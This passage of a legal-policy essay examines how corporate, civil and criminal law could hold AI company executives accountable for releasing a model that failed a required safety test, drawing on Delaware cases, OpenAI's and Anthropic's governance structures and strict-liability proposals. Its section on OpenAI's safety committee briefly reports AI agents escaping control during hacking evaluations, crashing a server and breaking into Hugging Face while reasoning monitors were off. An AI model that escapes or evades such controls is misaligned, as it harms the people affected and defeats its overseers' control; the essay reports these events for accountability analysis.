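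Suppose lawsuits would make R's company pay only a tenth of any external harm, perhaps because victims could not prove that the model caused their losses, or settled for little. If the $100 billion harm occurred, the company would pay $10 billion. With a 5% chance of harm, the company's expected cost is $0.5 billion, against a gain of $2 billion. Shareholders are $1.5 billion better off on average, and outsiders bear the remaining $4.5 billion of expected harm.

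The result depends heavily on how much of the harm the company has to pay for:

| Share of the harm the company pays | Expected cost to the company | Shareholders' average result | Average result on R's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2 billion gain | $6 million gain |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion gain | $4.5 million gain |
| 40% | $2 billion | Break even | Break even |
| 100% | $5 billion | $3 billion loss | $9 million loss |

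Society as a whole loses $3 billion on average in every row, but shareholders lose only if the company pays more than 40% of the harm. Below that level, an executive who cares only about shareholders will release the model, and a stricter duty of loyalty to them would not change the decision.

If the harm did occur, the company would have a real loss, and a shareholder could try to recover it from R. Even if R could hand over the $300 million that R's stake was worth before the accident and all $150 million from 15 years of pay, the company would recover only 4.5% of the $10 billion it had paid. That money would go to the company, so the victims would still be short $90 billion.

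R cannot claim, however, that the duty to shareholders required the release. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. The title of a lawyer's commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), makes the same distinction between what the law requires and what it allows. R could therefore have stopped the release, but the duty to shareholders gave R no reason to do so.

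### Shareholders who also own everything else

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to close this gap by suing Mark Zuckerberg and the company's other directors. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that own shares in companies across the economy. If Meta profits from practices that harm teenagers' mental health or spread misinformation, those investors may gain on their Meta shares but lose on the rest of their portfolios. McRitchie argued that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, so they must not pursue profits that damage the economy as a whole.

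This argument would matter a great deal in R's case, where outsiders bear $4.5 billion of expected harm that the company does not pay for. If more than a third of that harm fell on other companies in the same shareholders' portfolios, their losses there would exceed their $1.5 billion gain. R would then have left the shareholders worse off overall, even though their shares in R's company had risen.

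In dismissing *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Vice Chancellor Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of whatever else they hold. He gave the example of a factory that can use a cheap, dirty process or a cleaner, more expensive one. If the surrounding community bears most of the harm from the pollution, the owners profit from the dirty process. Laster called this "a serious concern", but concluded that state company law is "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities". Legislatures can prohibit or tax the pollution, but Delaware could not do the same through directors' duties because companies could avoid the new duty by incorporating in another state.

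Laster also doubted that the proposed duty would serve the public. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that investors with shares in every competitor in a market may gain if those companies all produce less and charge more. A duty to those investors could therefore encourage companies to overcharge everyone else. Companies that want to serve diversified investors can write that goal into their charters.

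The duty McRitchie wanted would have been poorly suited to protecting people from AI anyway, because a death would have mattered under it only to the extent that it reduced the value of investors' portfolios. A frontier developer could satisfy the duty while exposing people to serious danger, as long as their deaths would barely affect the stock market.

### The duty to watch for lawbreaking

Delaware sometimes holds directors responsible for failing to prevent harm to outsiders, if that harm also costs the company money. The rule comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for not stopping the payments. The court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but it explained that directors could be liable if they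 make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting to them whether the company is obeying the law, or if they consciously ignore its warnings.

A shareholder has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. The Caremark court called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. For more than 20 years, judges dismissed most such suits before trial.

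*Marchand v. Barnhill* made these suits more promising in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue because food safety was the most important legal risk for a company that made only ice cream. The parties settled for $60 million in 2020.

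The Boeing case shows how a settlement over directors' duties can compensate the company rather than the people harmed. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021, the Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with claims that the directors had no system for overseeing airplane safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the full amount to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims against the company. Boeing also agreed to governance changes, including appointing a director with experience in aviation safety, which may help future passengers more than the payment does.

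These cases were mainly about directors, but R is an officer. In January 2023, Laster held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight, normally limited to their own part of the business. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An AI company's head of safety could breach this duty by hiding a failed test from the board. The ruling did not lead to a payment, since the court later dismissed the claims against the directors and the suit against Fairhurst went no further.

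The duty of oversight is mostly irrelevant to R, who knew of the failed test and overrode it. It matters more for the people around R. If the board learned that R was about to release the model in breach of SB 53 and did nothing, its members could be liable for ignoring a warning. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee, which would make it harder for directors to say that they had not known.

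In the recent case *Brewer v. Turner*, directors of Regions Bank allegedly knew that the bank was charging illegal overdraft fees. The bank charged these fees on purchases that customers had enough money to cover when they made them. In November 2019, the board received a draft complaint from a former company lawyer, who said that the practice was illegal and that the bank had fired him for objecting. The bank kept charging the fees until July 2021. A federal regulator later found that the bank had delayed stopping while it looked for revenue to replace them. Regions paid about $141 million to customers and a $50 million penalty.

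A shareholder is trying to recover the $191 million from the directors. McCormick allowed the claims against those who were on the board when the warning arrived, and the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal in December 2025, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*. The suit could make directors more careful, but it is possible only because a regulator had already forced the bank to pay. If nobody had enforced the law, customers would have lost $141 million, shareholders would have kept the gain, and the directors would have owed the company nothing for it.

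### Breaking the law for profit

The litigation over Massey Energy, a coal company, provides the best case for using fiduciary duty against R. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The year before, federal inspectors had issued 515 citations and orders at the mine, with penalties totaling $897,325 (Bouchard, 2017, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*). Massey was worth roughly $3.5 billion, so it could easily afford to treat such penalties as a cost of doing business.

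Shareholders accused Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, and other executives and directors of deliberately putting production ahead of safety law. In his 2011 opinion, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". An executive who knowingly makes a company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the plan works. Executives who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but must try to comply with it in the meantime.

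This rule rejects the "law as price" view, which Laster traces to Chicago School scholars. On that view, a company should break a regulation whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. R's release would clearly be justified, because the gain is $2 billion and the penalty is $1 million. Under Delaware's rule, the size of the gain is no defense.

R therefore probably breached the duty of loyalty. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and R knew about both the test and the rule. If R also knew that the framework was legally binding, R knowingly made the company break the law. Neither the business judgment rule nor a clause in the charter would protect that decision. SB 53 thus has a larger effect than its small fines suggest, because making the framework binding turned a business decision into a question of loyalty.

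The remedy is much weaker than the duty. Damages compensate the company, and its only certain loss is the $1 million fine. If the court let R offset the fine with the $2 billion gain, R would owe nothing. Otherwise, R would owe about $1 million and still be $5 million ahead. Delaware's definition of the duty does not let managers treat a penalty as the price of breaking the law, but the measure of damages largely does. A separate fiduciary rule can make a disloyal manager give up profits without proof of loss, but only the company, or someone suing on its behalf, can invoke it.

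Shareholders may also have good reason not to sue. As Strine observed, mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not Massey's shareholders, and it was "hardly clear" that those shareholders would benefit from proving that their executives had broken the law. Such proof could expose the company to larger judgments and fines, including punitive damages. Shareholders of R's company would face the same problem. An email showing that R knew about the failed test would help their case against R, but it would help victims suing the company even more.

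The Massey shareholders' suit never went to trial. Alpha Natural Resources, a competitor, bought the company in 2011 and acquired its claims against the executives. Bouchard considered the claim viable but dismissed the suit in 2017 because the plaintiffs no longer owned Massey shares. The agreed merger price was 27% above Massey's share price on the day before the explosion. This increase shows how far shareholders' fortunes can diverge from those of the people who were hurt, although it does not show that shareholders profited from the disaster, since the value of coal companies can change for many reasons. A federal jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, so criminal law held him responsible even though the derivative suit could not.

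### Promises that are not law

The Massey rule applies only when a law is broken, so it does not cover every safety commitment. The closest precedent is the suit over SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020, it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Shareholders said the directors had ignored the company's cybersecurity but did not allege that SolarWinds had broken any law.

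The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023. *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reports that the Chancery judge stressed that no Delaware court had yet found directors potentially liable for failing to monitor a business risk when no legal violation was involved. King & Spalding's *Chancery Court Decision Illuminates Contours of Director Oversight Liability* notes that it remains undecided whether such liability could ever exist. A shareholder who relied on it would be asking a court to recognize a new kind of liability.

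Suppose R's company had less than $500 million in annual revenue, so SB 53 did not require it to follow a framework. It has published one voluntarily, and R breaks it in the same way. The danger to the public is the same, but R has not made the company break SB 53. If the board agrees to the release in good faith, the business judgment rule will normally protect the decision. The rule will also normally protect a large company's board if it agrees in good faith to break a promise about something no statute covers.

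R could still be liable for defying the board or for deceiving customers. Officers are agents of the company as well as fiduciaries, and Laster notes that this can require them to obey the board's decisions. If the board had ordered that no model be released after failing a test, R would breach that duty by releasing one that had failed. But the board could forgive R afterward or change the order beforehand. If R had the company keep telling customers that it followed the framework, the false statement could violate consumer protection or securities law, and the Massey rule would then apply to the lie.

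Breaking a contract is not ordinarily illegal in the sense the Massey rule requires, and companies often pay damages to get out of agreements they regret. An executive who breaks a safety promise may therefore still be loyal to the company, even if a customer could enforce that promise in court.

Even where a framework is legally binding, the Massey rule would not normally apply to an executive who honestly misread the framework or who had it weakened before the release.

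### Forgiveness and insurance

A claim for breach of fiduciary duty belongs to the company, which can settle it, sell it or decide not to pursue it, whereas the victim of a crime normally cannot cancel the prosecution, because a crime is an offense against the public. Shareholders can also give up some of their rights in advance. Weiss notes that startups can have investors sign agreements not to sue directors, and that such suits are rare in venture-backed companies anyway, because investors and founders worry about their reputations. Delaware courts will not let these agreements protect someone who intentionally harms the company, but that limit does not cover an executive who intended to enrich it.

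Insurance weakens the threat further. Companies buy policies that cover their directors and officers, and the Boeing settlement shows that an insurer can cover the whole bill. These policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a final judgment, which gives everyone a reason to settle first. In the Massey case, Strine explained that shareholders who refused to settle would have to prove that the executives acted with a guilty state of mind. If they succeeded, the insurance might not pay, and even wealthy defendants could not cover a loss of that size.

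Outsiders can benefit from a fiduciary claim if the company goes bankrupt, because an administrator can then pursue the claim for creditors, who may include people the company injured. In September 2025, a Delaware court allowed an administrator to bring oversight claims against the former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt company, according to Reed Smith. If R's model caused $100 billion in harm and courts held R liable for all of it, R might go bankrupt, and its victims would share whatever it had left with every other creditor.

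### Crimes of breach of trust

Some countries make disloyal management a crime, which would at least stop shareholders from forgiving it. Section 266 of the German criminal code, on breach of trust (*Untreue*), applies to people with a duty to look after someone else's financial interests. A manager who causes that person or company a financial loss by violating the duty can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 10 in especially serious cases.

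The loss requirement is strict. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that judges must establish the loss separately, not infer it from the manager's breach of duty, and must normally put a figure on it. German courts accept that a serious risk to a company's assets can amount to a present loss, so a prosecutor might point to the $0.5 billion that R's company can expect to pay. But courts generally set any gain from the same transaction against the loss, and R's company gained $2 billion. The $4.5 billion of expected harm to everyone else would not count, because R did not manage their finances.

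Japan's offense of special breach of trust carries up to 10 years in prison for directors and certain other managers. A conviction likewise requires that the manager caused the company financial damage and meant to harm the company or to benefit themselves or someone else. R's $6 million gain might satisfy the motive requirement, but the company still suffered no financial damage.

Some countries do not require an actual loss. In England, fraud by abuse of position carries up to 10 years in prison even if nobody loses money. But the offender must hold a position that involves protecting another person's financial interests, and must dishonestly abuse it to make a gain or to expose someone to a loss. R's position involves protecting the company's finances, and the release improved them. American prosecutors can charge a manager with depriving an employer of "honest services", which carries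 up to 20 years in prison, but since 2010 the Supreme Court has limited that offense to bribes and kickbacks, and R took neither.

A legislature could adapt these offenses by replacing financial loss to the company with danger to the public, so that the crime no longer depends on R's relationship with the shareholders. The legislature would then have to define how much danger the crime requires and which safety duties it covers, as Italy did in article 437-bis.

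## Can company structures or civil lawsuits make executives answer to the public?

Some AI companies have written duties to the public into their corporate structure, and a legislature could make developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause. Both measures go further than directors' ordinary duties, which give outsiders no claim. But outsiders can rarely enforce the public duties in a company's structure. The company would pay most of the damages, so an executive would usually lose only a small share of what the company loses.

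Full liability would still change R's decision in the original example, but not if the harm were less likely and far larger than the company's whole value.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Their directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. If R's company took this form, its directors would have to consider the $5 billion of expected external harm even if that harm never threatened profits.

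The board decides how much weight to give each interest, as a scholar of nonprofits explains in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, Delaware courts must accept their decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to people merely for having an interest in the public benefit.

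Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on an exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. While R's company remained private, shareholders would therefore need $2 billion worth of shares to sue. In an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes lawyers and former OpenAI employees objected that the only people with this power have strong financial reasons to favor profit. Even if a suit succeeded, the directors would probably not have to pay damages, because the charter can normally excuse them if they had no conflict of interest.

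### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

OpenAI has added a stronger rule for safety decisions. It began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the stock and the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the charity, and OpenAI accepted conditions so that they would not oppose its recapitalization. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.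 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection the day after the memorandum, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

If R's company had such a rule, its directors could not count the $2 billion gain in favor of the release, but they could still approve it for other reasons. OpenAI's charter states that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how the technology affects society. A director could sincerely believe that an early release keeps the company ahead of less careful rivals and so serves humanity. The rule excludes profit as a reason for taking a risk, but it doesn't limit how much risk directors may accept for other reasons.

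The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model stays within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. This power could close one of the gaps in SB 53, because the committee can still halt a release if the company weakens its framework. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that in May OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect and includes additional commitments, such as stopping further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability. If SB 53 fines apply only to breaches of the narrower framework, the committee is the main check on the commitments found only in the older one.

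Enforcement is weaker than these powers suggest. The only parties to the California agreement are the attorney general and OpenAI, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute between them. The agreement sets no fine for a breach and no penalty for executives. A person injured by a model could not sue under it.

Under charity law, an attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for betraying its purpose, and a court can remove them or make them repay what the charity lost. That gives the public an enforceable claim against Sam Altman, who sits on the Foundation's board as well as running the business. But if R were an officer of the business with no seat on the charity's board, R would have no such duty to uphold the charity's purpose. Any repayment would also go to the charity, so the amount would depend on the charity's loss and not on the danger to other people.

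The Foundation can also replace the directors of OpenAI Group, who can dismiss its executives. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreement, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director.

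OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, when it had more formal control over the business than it does now. The law professor Stavros Gadinis recalls in Fortune that pressure from Microsoft and about 700 employees reversed the decision. Altman was back within a week. A board may have the legal right to remove an executive and still be unable to do it if investors and staff are prepared to leave with that person.

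### What the safety committee did in 2026

The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said no one had resisted. Nobody has published which models were delayed or what the committee was worried about.

The break-in at Hugging Face began during internal testing, where the committee's role is much less clear. Not For Private Gain points to several decisions the committee might have stopped. After AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running during these evaluations. The critics say they do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether it played any part in these decisions.

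They also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit the final decision on safety.

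OpenAI responded by giving the committee a role in the investigation. In July, it said it would take its completed review to the committee and to its internal Safety Advisory Group. A few days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the review involved external advisers and that the committee was overseeing it. OpenAI published its technical report in August. The critics agree that the committee should oversee such a review, but that oversight doesn't show what the committee knew while the tests were running. Executives defeated the committee's purpose if they kept the warnings from it, and the committee itself failed if it knew and let the tests continue. The California agreement provides no penalty for anyone in either case.

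Both attorneys general have since acted. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has answered subpoenas mostly with already public material. OpenAI had promised the same office "timely information about its operations" in the 2025 agreement.

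California's unfair-competition law, on which the suit partly relies, allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. It applies to individuals too, so the state could in principle replace one of its unnamed defendants with an executive, but it would need evidence of what that executive decided. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on how the models behaved and neglect what managers chose to do may help OpenAI defend itself.

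### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced a different arrangement in 2023. A trust holds a special class of shares, and its trustees, who own no Anthropic stock themselves, use those shares to elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees are meant to ensure that the company balances profit against its public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he took a government post and later joined OpenAI's Foundation.

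The trustees are more independent than a board that mostly overlaps with the one it supervises. They own nothing that would gain value from an early release, and their appointees can outvote the other directors once they hold a majority of seats. But the trust acts by choosing directors, so an executive who overrides a safety rule would face dismissal at worst. R would lose $10 million a year in pay but could keep the shares and look for work at a competitor.

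The public cannot enforce the trust. As Anthropic and its advisers described it in 2023, only the company and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough could. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects investors from incompetent trustees, but it could also let the people the trust is supposed to restrain weaken it.

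### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, sued in federal court to enforce its founding promise. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning the charity's work into a profit-making business. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the for-profit structure and make the defendants give up their gains.

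Musk's lawsuit threatened executives more directly than any other measure considered so far. If he had won everything he asked for, Altman could have lost money and his position.

On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise or whether a founder's promise of this kind is enforceable. Gadinis reports that the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself.

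The time limit for suing is a serious obstacle for anyone who relies on such a promise. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, adding a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganizing again in 2025. A donor who sues at the first stage may be able to show little harm, but if the donor waits until the breach is obvious, a court may count the time limit from the earlier warning signs.

Few people could bring such a case. The attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose, and someone who merely stands to benefit from safe AI usually has no right to sue. Musk had been a founder and major donor, could pay for years of litigation, and owned a competing AI company. His motives do not make the claims wrong, but the public cannot rely on an aggrieved billionaire to enforce each safety promise.

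### Making the company pay for all the harm

Victims of an AI accident can already sue for damages, and many have sued OpenAI. Ordinary negligence law requires them to prove that the company was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is inside its laboratories. Strict liability removes that requirement. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so a demolition company must pay for a house it damages even if it took every reasonable precaution.

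Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts or legislatures should hold developers of the most capable models liable for all the harm those models cause, even if the developer broke no rule. A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, and this liability would give it a financial reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. The government would not have to specify the right test or threshold, and the developer could not escape liability by weakening its safety framework.

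The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable if an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. These totals could come from a single event or accumulate over 12 months. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury. An attorney general could also sue for civil penalties.

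The bill would make a large difference to R's company, which paid only 10% of the external harm in the earlier example. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their losses, so the company might not pay for all of the harm, but the release would be a bad investment if the company had to pay for more than the break-even share of 40%.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company is worth A and its model has a probability p of causing harm H, shareholders' expected loss from liability is at most p times the smaller of H and A. R's company is worth $100 billion, which is also the harm in the original example. In the table, the expected harm stays at $5 billion as the accident becomes larger and less likely. The table assumes full strict liability and no insurance.

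| External harm | Chance | Expected cost to shareholders | Shareholders' average result | Average result on R's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5% | $5 billion | $3 billion loss | $9 million loss |
| $200 billion | 2.5% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss | $1.5 million loss |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion gain | $4.5 million gain |
| $10 trillion | 0.05% | $0.05 billion | $1.95 billion gain | $5.85 million gain |

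Once the harm exceeds $100 billion, further harm doesn't add to the shareholders' risk. Only the probability matters to them, and if it is below 2%, they can expect to profit from the release. Liability therefore protects least against the rare, enormous accidents that worry people most about frontier AI.

Victims would probably recover less than the table implies. Much of the $100 billion reflects investors' expectations of future earnings, which would collapse after a catastrophe. Shareholders would lose their money, but the company could not pay the same amount to the people it had harmed.

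Weil proposes charging companies for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller accidents. Suppose that R's model has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, as in the third row, and a 5% chance of a lesser accident that causes $1 billion. The company would not pay for $4.5 billion of the expected harm from the catastrophe. If a court added $90 billion in punitive damages after the lesser accident, the company's expected cost would rise by 5% of $90 billion, which equals the $4.5 billion it would otherwise not pay.

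The arithmetic works, but American courts would have trouble ordering such an award. The Supreme Court has held since 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and this award would be 90 times. At nine times, the company's total expected cost would be only about $1 billion, and the release would still make money. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. And a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first.

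Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, so that an insurer's money would be available for claims as well as the company's. An insurer that had to cover R's release might refuse after seeing the failed test, or charge so much that the release would be unprofitable. This check would be valuable because the insurer could act before anyone was hurt. But no insurer could cover a $1 trillion claim, and the Future of Life Institute itself says that a single AI failure could exceed what any insurer can absorb.

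An AI company can go bankrupt. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026. WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 24 attorneys general are asking for any sale of its assets to include safeguards for children and for users' private conversations. Anyone with an unpaid claim for damages against the company now has to compete with its other creditors.

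### The executive's own money

Strict liability of this kind affects R mainly by lowering the value of R's shares, and R may be able to sell them first. If investors know about the failed test and understand the liability, the shares fall at once and R loses money. If the company has kept the result secret, the shares rise by 2%, and R can sell at the higher price before any accident, leaving the buyers with the risk that R created.

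Victims can sometimes also sue an executive personally. Under ordinary American tort law, officers who direct or take part in a wrongful act are liable even if they were acting for the company. For example, Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit over her son's death named Character.AI's two founders as well as the company. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

A personal lawsuit would frighten R more than a claim against the company, but R could pay even less of the damage than the company could. After a $100 billion accident, R's shares would be almost worthless, and 15 years of pay would cover 0.15% of the damage. The company can often reimburse officers who acted in good faith, and insurance may pay for a settlement, as in derivative suits. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not increase R's personal liability because it makes only developers strictly liable.

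### What remains for criminal law

Strict liability is the better tool where nobody decided to break a rule, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Unlike criminal punishment of an individual, it compensates victims and makes a company look for dangers that its executives do not yet know about.

R's case is different because R knew about the failed test. There is a 95% chance that the release harms no one, and then no victim can sue and R keeps the $6 million. If the harm is improbable but enormous, R is better off taking the risk even under full liability. The structural safeguards could stop R before the release, but afterward they offer little beyond dismissal.

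A criminal offense could apply from the moment of release. A prosecutor would bring the case for the public, and would not need to own shares, have donated or have been injured. Neither the company nor its insurer could take on a prison sentence for R. If the offense covered only knowing overrides, honest mistakes would be left to strict liability, but the prosecutor would have to prove exactly what R knew and decided.

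## Who could be convicted, and what would prosecutors have to prove?

R would be easy to convict of a knowing override, because R saw the failed test, knew the rule and made the decision alone. In a real company, one person might see the test, another know the rule and a third make the decision. Prosecutors could then fail to prove that any one person knowingly broke the rule, even if everyone agreed that the release broke it.

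Lawmakers and courts have dealt with this problem in other industries. Under American food and drug law, courts can convict a manager who had the power to prevent a violation, even without proof that the manager knew about it. American securities law requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and British banking law requires banks to name the person responsible for each important area. None of these approaches has sent many senior executives to prison. For a case like R's, requiring a signed certification is probably the most useful approach, because a well-designed form would show the failed test to the person who decides.

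### Degrees of fault

Crimes differ in the state of mind prosecutors must prove. Throughout this table, R releases a model that has failed a required test, but R's knowledge or behavior varies from row to row.

| What R knows and does | Degree of fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R never asks for the result, although a careful executive would have | Negligence | R should have known of the risk but did not |
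| R knows the test is unfinished and that the last three versions failed it, and does not wait | Recklessness | R was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason |
| A colleague says the result looks bad, and R tells the testers not to send it until after the release | Deliberate ignorance | R suspected the truth and took steps to avoid learning it |
| R reads the failed result and knows the framework requires a pass | Knowledge | R was aware of the facts that made the release a breach |
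| R also reads a lawyer's memo saying that the release would violate SB 53 | Willfulness | R was aware that the release was unlawful |

Most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge, while some regulatory ones require willfulness, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers. Prosecutors can establish knowledge by proving deliberate ignorance. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the person must believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and that carelessness is not enough. An executive who leaves an attachment unopened only because they are too busy does not meet this standard.

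A willfulness requirement would protect an executive who honestly misread the framework. A knowledge requirement usually would not, because a mistake about what a rule means is normally no excuse. A mistake about the model could be a defense under either requirement. If OpenAI's reading of its framework is right, an executive who mistakenly believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy would be innocent because they did not know the fact that made the release a breach.

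Knowing that a release breaks a rule is also different from knowing that it will hurt someone. R knows for certain that the test failed, but the chance of harm is only 5%. If people died and prosecutors charged R with homicide, the trial would largely be about how serious that risk looked beforehand, and juries in such cases have both acquitted and convicted. Just Security notes that Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller had disregarded advice to muzzle them.

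One failed test is much weaker evidence of danger than 30 incidents. If the offense were knowingly breaching a safety framework, prosecutors would avoid much of this argument, because they would have to prove only what R knew about the test and the rule.

Negligence is usually not enough for a long prison sentence. But in Australia, company officers can face up to 25 years if negligence causes a death at work, according to Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses there.

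### When nobody has the whole picture

Suppose R's company divides up the decision. The head of testing sees the failed result and enters it in a database, but does not authorize the release. R authorizes it without knowing about the failure, by signing a form that says only that testing is complete. The chief executive set the release date a month ago, has heard nothing since, and does not sign the form.

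Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the "many hands" problem, in which a company causes a bad outcome but so many people took part that no individual is clearly responsible. Krook adds that teams of AI agents can create the same problem. Courts cannot convict an individual by adding together what different employees knew, though they have sometimes convicted companies this way. A federal appeals court used this approach in 1987 against a Boston bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals.

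Even if the head of testing had emailed the result to R, prosecutors would have to prove that R received the email, read it and understood that the framework required a pass. If jurors thought each of these was 90% likely, and the three were independent, the chance that all were true would be 73%, which leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff and a separate team each had part of the warning. When warnings are split this way, prosecutors may charge whoever was closest to the accident. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

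### Convicting the person who could have prevented it

The Supreme Court established the responsible corporate officer doctrine in 1943. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that shipped mislabeled and adulterated drugs, and a jury convicted him but not the company. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that consumers could not protect themselves from bad drugs, so Congress could place the burden on people who stood "in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they did not know they were doing anything wrong.

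The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees and 874 stores. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and contaminated food there in March 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Prosecutors responded with a letter that the Food and Drug Administration had sent him in 1970 about similar problems in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people were in charge. The letter showed that Park had reason to doubt his system before the Baltimore inspections.

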